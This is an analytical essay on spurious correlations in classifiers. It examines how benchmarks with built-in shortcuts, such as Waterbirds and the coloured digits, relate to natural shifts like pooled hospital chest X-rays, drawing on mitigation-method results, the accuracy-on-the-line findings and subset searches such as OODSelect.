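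Even rare correlations can be harmful. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) added small patterns to a few training images of one class and found that networks learned to associate the patterns with that class.

### When can every image contain a strong hint?

Kuang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect low prevalence when the label and the attribute each have two values. To simplify the proofs, they replace the KL divergence with relative strength, which is the increase in the matching label's share when the attribute value is present, divided by the largest possible increase. Water raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 85%, or 62 of a possible 77 points, so its relative strength is 0.81.

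Their first proposition is that both attribute values can be strong hints only if the attribute is about as frequent as the label. If 23% of birds are waterbirds but half of the backgrounds show water, then at most 46% of the water backgrounds can have a waterbird. More precisely, if p is the label's share and both relative strengths exceed θ, the attribute's share q must satisfy

$$\frac{\theta p}{1-p+\theta p}\;\le\; q\;\le\;\frac{p}{\theta(1-p)+p}$$

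For waterbirds and θ = 0.8, the share of water backgrounds must lie between 19% and 27% (it is 26%), but for θ = 0.1 it can be anywhere from 3% to 75%. The proposition guarantees a close match only when the hints are very strong, so it cannot explain why COCO and COMPAS have a low prevalence at a low threshold. The two thresholds are also on different scales. Measured by relative strength, men in CelebA score 0.86 and women 0.11, so a threshold of 0.1 would give CelebA a prevalence of 1 instead of 0.42.

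The second proposition concerns attributes and labels that are equally frequent but far from an even split. The rarer attribute value then becomes a stronger hint and the common one a weaker hint. With a relative strength of 0.9, the formulas give:

| Share of the rarer label and attribute value | Magnitude, rarer value | Magnitude, common value | Prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
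| **50%** | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| **10%** | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1 |
| **5%** | 2.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| **1%** | 2.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If 99% of images already have the common label, the common attribute value can't make that label much more likely. Kuang and colleagues conclude that a high prevalence requires an even split, but the table shows that a split of 10% to 90% is still enough at their threshold. The argument works well for rare things such as skateboards or watermarks, but less well for attributes that take a common value in every image, such as gender, background or the hospital that made a scan.

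### What weaker correlations do to mitigation methods

The more practical question is whether methods that succeed on the usual benchmarks still work when the correlation is weaker or rarer. Kuang and colleagues tested methods that need no group labels. Most of these, like Just Train Twice, use the mistakes of a first network to train a second one. Learning from Failure trains both together and weights each image by

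$$W(x)=\frac{\ell_{\text{first}}(x)}{\ell_{\text{first}}(x)+\ell_{\text{second}}(x)}$$

where the two terms are the networks' losses on that image. If the first network's loss is 3 and the second's is 1, the image gets a weight of 0.75. If the first network's loss is only 0.1, the weight drops to 0.09. Another method, DisEnt, also separates the features of the object from those of the cue and swaps them between images.

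One of their test sets was a ten-class version of the coloured digits. They varied how many colours had a matching digit and how often the match held. The table shows average accuracy on balanced test images. The repaired versions include a change that Kuang and colleagues propose.

| | Ten colours, 98% match | One colour, 98% match | Ten colours, 50% match | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
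| **Their description** | High magnitude, high prevalence | High magnitude, low prevalence | Low magnitude, low prevalence | Unbiased |
| **ERM** | 53.4% | 89.8% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| **Learning from Failure** | 64.6% | 63.3% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| **Learning from Failure, repaired** | 68.0% | 89.1% | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| **DisEnt** | 67.4% | 72.2% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| **DisEnt, repaired** | 70.5% | 89.0% | 91.4% | 92.2% |

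In the first column, which resembles the usual benchmarks, both methods beat ERM by more than 10 points. In the other columns, they score 17 to 27 points lower than ERM. On data with no correlation, Learning from Failure scores 24 points below ERM, which is a serious risk for a developer who suspects a shortcut but hasn't confirmed one. The results were similar on a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs in which the type of damage to an image predicts its class.

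Kuang and colleagues attribute the failure to what the first network learns. If every colour predicts a digit, the first network can rely on colour, and its mistakes are mostly on images whose colour doesn't match the digit. If only one colour predicts a digit, colour doesn't help with most images, so the first network has to learn shapes as well. Its loss on ordinary digits is then low, so they get little weight and the second network learns too little from them. On digits in the nine other colours, Learning from Failure scored 63.7%, compared with 90.3% for ERM. In a further experiment, Learning from Failure's accuracy generally rose with the number of colours that had a matching digit.

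This explanation fits the one-colour version better than the 50% version, which has no neutral images under the paper's classification. The first network probably learns the shapes there too, since the colour is wrong half the time.

The names of the settings are also questionable. By the paper's formula, a 50% match among ten digits has a magnitude of 0.37, twice that of being male in CelebA. All ten colours exceed the 0.1 threshold, so the prevalence is 1. In the one-colour version, the matching colour has a magnitude of 3.2. If all colours are equally common, 98% of the images of one digit have that colour, so any other colour nearly rules the digit out. Each of the other nine colours then has a magnitude of 0.29, and the prevalence is again 1. In COCO, by contrast, most men appear without a skateboard, so its absence is weak evidence. A closer imitation would give the colour to only a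 small share of one digit's images.

### Hiding the object from the first network

The proposed repair, Debias in Destruction, keeps the first network from learning the core feature. For that network only, it cuts each image into square tiles and shuffles them, which destroys a digit's shape but leaves its colour. For CelebA, where the label is hair colour, it converts the images to greyscale instead, and for text it shuffles the words. The method doesn't require knowing the spurious attribute, but it does require knowing the core feature and how to destroy it.

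The repair raised accuracy by an average of 16.6 points for Learning from Failure and 11.7 for DisEnt across the two settings with weaker correlations, both test sets and two accuracy measures. Most of this gain only undoes the harm, and neither repaired method beats ERM outside the first column of the table. The repair did best on digits that contradict the single predictive colour, where Learning from Failure reached 90.5% and ERM 85.2%. It had no such advantage on the damaged photographs.

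The gain also depended on tile size. On the damaged photographs with a single predictive kind of damage, tiles of size 8 raised the average accuracy of Learning from Failure from 54.2% to 63.1%. Tiles of size 2, 4 and 16 gave accuracies between 53.7% and 55.4%. A developer without group labels would struggle to find the right size.

On real data, Kuang and colleagues applied the repair to Just Train Twice:

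| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Just Train Twice | Just Train Twice, repaired | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA hair colour** | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| **MultiNLI (text)** | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| **CivilComments (text)** | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.2% |

Just Train Twice already did much better than ERM on CelebA and on the online comments in CivilComments, so existing methods do not always fail on real correlations. But it lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.8% to 80.5%. The ERM baseline may also be weak, since Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% on CelebA's worst group by tuning ERM carefully.

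On Waterbirds, the repair raised the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice from 65.3% to 82.7%, a bigger gain than on any of the three real datasets. The prevalence on Waterbirds is 1, so this gain can't come from handling neutral images. Shuffling seems to help the first network rely on the shortcut even when every image contains it.

### A cue in every chest X-ray

Medical scans are a natural counterexample to the claim that real correlations are rare. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of scans (14,515 of 42,396) had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% (1,353 of 112,120) at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Knowing where a scan comes from therefore makes its label much easier to predict.

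A network identified the right hospital system for 99.95% of the NIH test scans and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH scan were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random scan without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ranking the pooled scans by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on the pooled data reached 0.931 on new pooled scans, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the NIH and 0.815 at a third hospital system in Indiana.

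In the pooled data, the magnitude is 0.155 for Mount Sinai and 0.134 for the NIH. Every scan comes from one of the two, so the prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 is 1. Both magnitudes are less than half of the 0.37 in Kuang and colleagues' "low magnitude" setting, although they write that a low magnitude cannot occur together with a high prevalence. The X-rays support their claim that real correlations are weaker than built-in ones, but not their claim that real ones affect few images.

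In another experiment, Zech and colleagues sampled 10,000 patients from each of the two hospital systems and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. The magnitudes in this table follow from the shares:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH | Bias magnitudes | AUC on new scans from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5% and 5%** | 0 and 0 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| **9% and 1%** | 0.01 and 0.04 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
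| **9.9% and 0.1%** | 0.02 and 0.15 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The middle row has a prevalence of 0 at a threshold of 0.1, yet the network clearly used the difference between the hospitals, so a fixed threshold can miss a shortcut that matters. The magnitudes are small because pneumonia is rare in both places, not because the hospital is a poor cue. The drop in Indiana is less certain than the rise on the pooled scans because the Indiana data include only 39 cases of pneumonia.

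The strong correlation arose because researchers combined two sources with very different patients. Most Mount Sinai scans came from people too ill to go to the radiology department, and the program that labelled them also applied the pneumonia label more liberally. Within Mount Sinai, the cue was much weaker. The network could separate portable scans from the wards and the emergency department without error, but the pneumonia rates were 41.1% for the ward scans and 32.8% for the emergency department scans, which gives magnitudes of about 0.01 or less.

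Pooling is common, however, because few hospitals have enough cases of their own. Yang and colleagues include a multi-site chest X-ray set in SubpopBench. Of its 338,134 training images, 88.5% fall into one group, while the smallest group has 574. Collecting scans from one region may not avoid the problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on scans from new hospital systems. Models trained on data from a single region also did well on new scans from their own dataset but poorly on scans from elsewhere.

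## Whether results on built shortcuts carry over to natural shifts

Suppose a hospital is considering an X-ray classifier that its developer trained with the mitigation method that did best on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds result could support three claims. The weakest is that shortcuts can make a classifier fail. A stronger claim is that the same models will fail in the hospital as on Waterbirds. The developer needs a third claim, that the best method on Waterbirds is also the best one for X-rays.

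Getting from the benchmark to the hospital takes four premises:

1. Networks learn a cue if it predicts the label in training.
2. Ordinary training data contain such cues.
3. When people use the classifier, the link between cue and label changes enough that relying on the cue does harm.
4. A model or method that resists the built cue also resists the cues in ordinary data.

The first premise is enough to show that a failure can occur, but predicting which models will fail or which method will work best requires all four.

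Built datasets provide excellent evidence that networks learn predictive cues, and they don't need to be realistic to show this. The networks that failed when the link between colour and label was reversed did well once the colour was removed. There is also good evidence that ordinary data contain such cues, including the watermark on ImageNet's carton images and the metal tokens in X-rays, although Kuang and colleagues argue that most natural cues affect few images.

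It is harder to know how often the link changes, but Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives one example of how it can. Researchers trained a model to recognize a collapsed lung, and many of the X-rays with that label also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier is most useful before the diagnosis, when there is no tube, so a model that relies on tubes would miss the patients who need it most.

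### Synthetic damage and natural shifts

Researchers had already asked a similar question about damaged images. Many robustness tests add noise, blur or artificial snow to photographs, in the hope that a classifier that handles these changes will handle new conditions in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) checked this with 204 ImageNet classifiers and 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They call a shift synthetic if someone altered the images to test robustness, and natural if the images are unmodified.

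Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, which would make any two tests appear to agree. Taori and colleagues therefore measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy under shift, and β is a trend fitted to models without special robustness training. If models with 90% standard accuracy typically get 80% under shift, one that gets 83% has an effective robustness of three points.

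Taori and colleagues compared models' effective robustness under synthetic shifts with that on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by the same procedure as the original. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes computed to fool a model. The correlations may be low partly because there was little effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict. Among the more accurate models, the best exceeded the trend by only about two points. But the results were similar on the other natural shifts they tested. One exception was that a training method using synthetic distortions helped on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

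A more recent study seems to contradict this. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compared how well segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, performed on 15 synthetic corruptions and on real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. All the models were trained on the same street scenes.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
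|---|---|---|
| **Average of all 15** | All conditions | 0.759 |
| **Snow** | Snow | 0.867 |
| **Frost** | Fog | 0.680 |
| **Fog** | Fog | 0.349 |
| **Brightness** | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average, but they correlated raw performance without adjusting for how well each model does on uncorrupted images. The 0.759 may therefore largely reflect that some models are better at everything, and the two studies may disagree less than they appear to.

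In tests of single corruptions, artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a built test may not be the best predictor of the real condition it is named after. Similarly, a dataset with built-in background shortcuts may not predict how models perform when real backgrounds change.

Neither study tested shortcuts, though. A misleading background suggests a wrong answer, rather than just making the picture harder to read as blur does. Taori and colleagues also tested no group DRO models, because they knew of none trained on ImageNet.

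### Accuracy on the line

The main reason to doubt that shortcuts matter much in practice is a regularity in how models respond to natural shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They measured each model's ordinary accuracy, on new images from the training distribution, and its shifted accuracy, on images from elsewhere, then plotted one against the other.

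Before plotting, they stretched both axes with the probit function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. This gives a gain from 97% to 98% more room than a gain from 60% to 61%. On many shifts, the models then fell almost exactly on a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains:

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
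| **CIFAR-10** | Newly collected images of the same classes | 0.997 |
| **ImageNet** | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| **Satellite images** | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| **Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks** | New cameras | 0.881 |
| **Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch** | New cameras | 0.536 |
| **CIFAR-10** | Added random noise | 0.44 |

Models that were more accurate on ordinary test data were also more accurate on shifted data, although accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data. Training for longer, using more data or changing the settings changed both accuracies but not the linear relationship between them.

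This pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that shortcuts are a common problem. A shortcut that fails under the shift raises ordinary accuracy and lowers shifted accuracy, so if models differed in how much they relied on such shortcuts, some of the models with the highest ordinary accuracy should do worst under the shift. Miller and colleagues don't conclude that spurious correlations are rare, but others often read the pattern that way.

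*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) covers 172 pairs of training and test datasets. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift tended to rise together, but the relation depended heavily on the dataset. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse under shift. This happened on slides of breast tissue from different hospitals and on four of the five other datasets examined. In such cases, a developer who picks the model with the highest ordinary accuracy would miss the one that does best under shift.

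Miller and colleagues also proposed a mathematical model of when to expect a line. In it, the shift weakens all the useful signals by the same factor and moves the data in a random direction. With thousands of features, a random direction is almost unrelated to the few directions that a classifier uses, so it affects all classifiers about equally. The line can break down if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction instead. A shift that makes a shortcut fail is more like the adversary's choice, since it changes the feature that the models learned to use.

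### How much a cue has to weaken

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that a test set may show accuracy on the line because it does not penalize models for using a shortcut. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that for a test to be useful, the link between cue and label must reverse or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

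A two-feature example shows how weak is weak enough. Let the label y be 1 or −1. The core feature has an average value of y and the cue has an average value of sy, both with independent normal noise of variance 1. The strength s is 1 in training and may change at test time. A classifier adds the core feature to w times the cue and answers with the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+ws}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right)$$

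where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the average evidence for the right answer, and the denominator is the size of the noise. Differentiating the fraction shows that accuracy rises with w as long as w is below s, and falls after that. In training, where s is 1, the best weight is therefore 1. If the strength drops to 0.5 at test time, the best weight is 0.5, and giving the cue any more weight lowers accuracy.

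| Weight on the cue | Training, s = 1 | Test, s = 0.5 | Test, s = 0 | Test, s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| **0.5** | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| **1** | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier that relies fully on the cue still does better than the one that ignores it when the cue loses half its strength. It does worse only when (1 + s)/√2 is less than 1, which happens when the cue's strength s is below about 0.41. A cue of that strength, used alone, would still be right 66% of the time, compared with 84% in training.

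The threshold depends on how strong the cue was to begin with. If its strength in training was t, the best training classifier does worse than one that ignores the cue only when

$$\frac{s}{t}<\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{1+t^2}}$$

The right-hand side is always below one half, so in this example a cue has to lose more than half of its strength before ignoring it would have been better, and a very strong cue has to lose even more. Many natural shifts could therefore weaken a spurious correlation considerably without making it a mistake to use the shortcut.

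This may also explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method clearly beat ERM on DomainBed. If a cue still predicts the label at test time, removing it won't improve accuracy and may reduce it.

### What a line does and doesn't rule out

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a spurious feature and concludes that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. In the two-feature example, whether it disappears also depends on which models are compared. The table's three classifiers differ only in how much weight they give the cue, and their accuracy ranking reverses when the cue becomes useless.

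Suppose that all the models give the cue a weight of 1 but differ in how well they detect the core feature. A model that detects it as well as before drops from 92.1% to 76.0% when the cue becomes useless, while one that detects it twice as clearly drops from 98.3% to 92.1%. Such models form a straight line on the probit scale, although all of them lose accuracy because of the shortcut. Accuracy on the line therefore shows that models with higher accuracy before the shift also have higher accuracy after it, but it doesn't show that shortcuts are harmless.

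On Waterbirds, adjusting group DRO for small groups raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy. Moving from the smallest DINOv2 model to the largest, which probably improves bird recognition in general, also raised worst-group accuracy, without any mitigation method.

The opposite pattern, a negative correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy, doesn't prove there is a shortcut either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label, can be enough to produce it. A model that fits the noise learns to use the nuisance features, which can cause errors when those features change.

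### Which test sets punish the shortcut

Most of the datasets from DomainBed and WILDS audited in the same misspecification paper show accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. The table applies this criterion to datasets with published correlations, with both accuracies on the probit scale. The result for the coloured digits follows from how the dataset works.

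| Shifted test data | Correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| **Colored MNIST, reversed colours** | Negative for models that differ in their use of colour | Yes |
| **New CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets** | Above 0.99 | No |
| **Satellite images, later years** | 0.99 | No |
| **Wildlife cameras, one new location** | 0.89 | No |
| **Chest X-rays, new hospital system** | 0.86 | No |
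| **Sketches, after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons** | 0.81 | No |
| **Tissue slides, new hospital** | Differs between studies | Unclear |

Colored MNIST passes the test because the classifiers that gain most from colour in training lose most when the colours are reversed. The result also depends on the training data. When Salaudeen and Koyejo added another training environment with mostly reversed colours, the worst result across environments came much closer to the typical one.

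Waterbirds also meets the condition on the cue because its balanced test set removes the link between bird and background. As expected, the datasets that clearly pass are ones whose makers designed the change, so we can infer little about natural shifts from them.

On the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Teney and colleagues found a negative relation, while a later study with 944 models found a positive one. The studies used different collections of models, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

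The misspecification paper recommends looking for natural events that change a correlation, such as a pandemic. According to Stanford HAI, it also advises preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is sensible for developing methods that resist shortcuts, because a test without a harmful shift can't show whether they work. But benchmarks chosen this way can't show how often harmful shifts occur, and neither can WILDS.

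### Searching for images on which better models do worse

A shortcut may fail on some images in a test set and still work on the rest, so the average could hide the harm. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for such images with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure their ordinary accuracy.
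2. Record which of the shifted test images each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose how many images to select.
4. Give every image a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights to make the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the selected images as low as possible.

The last step minimizes

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{selected}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

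where s_j is the weight of image j and S is the chosen number of images. The second term, with strength λ, keeps the total weight close to S. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so the method improves the weights gradually, as in training a network.

Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. These are the largest subsets they found:

| | Full shifted test set | Largest subset with a reversal | Share |
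|---|---|---|---|
| **Chest X-rays** | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| **Online comments** | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| **Tissue slides, hospital 5** | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| **Objects from four photo collections** | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| **Tissue slides, hospital 4** | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| **Wildlife cameras** | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| **Sketches** | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation can reverse strongly. On the wildlife pictures, it is 0.89 for the full set but −0.77 for a selected subset of 1,000. The subset includes partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the pictures left out include centred bobcats in daylight.

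A search for images with a certain pattern will find that pattern even if it is meaningless, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images with one set of models and calculated the correlations with another. The reversal also held when the two sets of models used different types of network, though its strength changed. By comparison, random subsets of the images kept the positive correlation of the full set, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero.

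These checks make it unlikely that the reversal is an accident of these models. They don't show that a shortcut causes the reversal, because all the models were trained on the same data and may share errors for other reasons. Both steps also use the same test images. A stricter test would turn the selection into a rule, such as "infrared pictures of partly hidden animals", and apply it to pictures from another camera.

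The size of the subsets can also give the wrong impression. Take two models and 1,000 invented test images:

| | Images | Weaker model correct | Stronger model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both models are always right** | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| **The stronger model does better** | 250 | 125 | 200 |
| **The weaker model does better** | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| **All images** | 1,000 | 815 (81.5%) | 860 (86.0%) |
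| **All except the 250 that favour the stronger model** | 750 | 690 (92.0%) | 660 (88.0%) |

Discarding the 250 images on which the stronger model does better leaves 75% of the set, and the weaker model does better on that subset. But only 150 images, or 15% of the full set, cause the reversal. The chest X-ray subset could likewise contain many scans unrelated to a shortcut.

Wrong labels could account for images like those 150. In a two-class task, a model is counted as correct on a mislabelled image only if it misreads the image, and weaker models misread more images. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the explanation, because the correlation is near zero on the most misclassified images. That comparison is less conclusive than it sounds, because nearly every model gets those images wrong, which leaves little difference between weak and strong models to measure.

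It would help to know what the selected images have in common. For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues report statistically significant differences between the subset and the full set in sex, race, medical devices and a category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. They put the pleural category at 61% in the full set and 68% in the subset, but these can't be shares of all scans, because 39% of the subset has no finding. For the photographs, they had AI models describe the differences. The descriptions included "extreme weather conditions" for both the sketches and the wildlife pictures, and the researchers acknowledge that the results were inconsistent.

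Running the same search on held-back images from the original hospitals would be a useful control. If it found equally large reversals there, the reversals could not be due to the change of hospital. Without that control, the subsets are best treated as a list of images worth examining and good evidence that a single correlation can hide very different behaviour within a test set.

### Do the rankings carry over?

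A network trained on Waterbirds can only label images as landbirds or waterbirds, so it can't be used to diagnose X-rays. The pretrained network that a developer starts from can carry over, and so can the training method. A direct test would score the same networks or methods on a built shortcut and on a natural shift where relying on a shortcut hurts performance, then compare the two rankings. The closest evidence is limited and comes from studies with other aims.

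Rammohan and colleagues' results for pretrained networks are mixed. The largest DINOv2 model beat the smallest on both Waterbirds and MetaShift's unedited photographs of cats and dogs. But OpenCLIP came last of the three on Waterbirds and first on MetaShift, so choosing a model for MetaShift by its Waterbirds score would have ruled out the best one. CounterAnimal is a poor check on such rankings because its selection of backgrounds puts CLIP models at a disadvantage.

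Jeon and colleagues, in the broadest comparison of methods, found that the benefit of pretraining carried over from constructed shifts to natural ones, but the benefit of augmentation without pretraining did not. However, neither method was designed specifically to remove shortcuts, and the natural datasets may not contain a shift that lowers the accuracy of models that rely on shortcuts.

Methods that do target shortcuts have a worse record. In DomainBed, IRM did far better than ERM on the coloured digits but worse on average across the other six datasets. Group DRO improved on ERM on Waterbirds in every published comparison above, but in WILDS it did so only on the dataset with a pure subpopulation shift. This suggests Group DRO's advantage carries over to shifts of the same kind.

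The chest X-ray results in SubpopBench show how easily a ranking can appear to carry over. Without group labels, the order on Waterbirds from worst to best was ERM, resampling by class, group DRO and deep feature reweighting. The order was the same on CheXpert and reversed on MIMIC-CXR. The agreement with CheXpert probably has little to do with shortcuts, since that dataset's main problem is class imbalance. The disagreement with MIMIC-CXR is also weak evidence, because all four scores there were within 1.5 points of each other. Bell and colleagues tried to choose a method for Dollar Street based on the closest benchmark, but gained very little.

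A poor match between rankings isn't necessarily a flaw in the built dataset. In the two-feature example, the classifier that ignores the cue is the best of the three when the cue becomes useless and the worst when the cue keeps half its strength. A mitigation method could therefore work as intended on Waterbirds and still perform worse than ERM on a natural shift that leaves the shortcut useful. To choose between the method and ERM, a developer has to know how the cue will change, which can't be learned from a Waterbirds score.

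The pneumonia scans of Zech and colleagues would allow a more direct test of the developer's claim. The hospital is a natural cue whose correlation with pneumonia is known in the pooled training data, and it no longer helps on scans from a third hospital system, in Indiana. One could train the methods from the Waterbirds comparisons on the pooled scans and rank them on the Indiana scans, but this would take many more cases of pneumonia than the Indiana scans contain.
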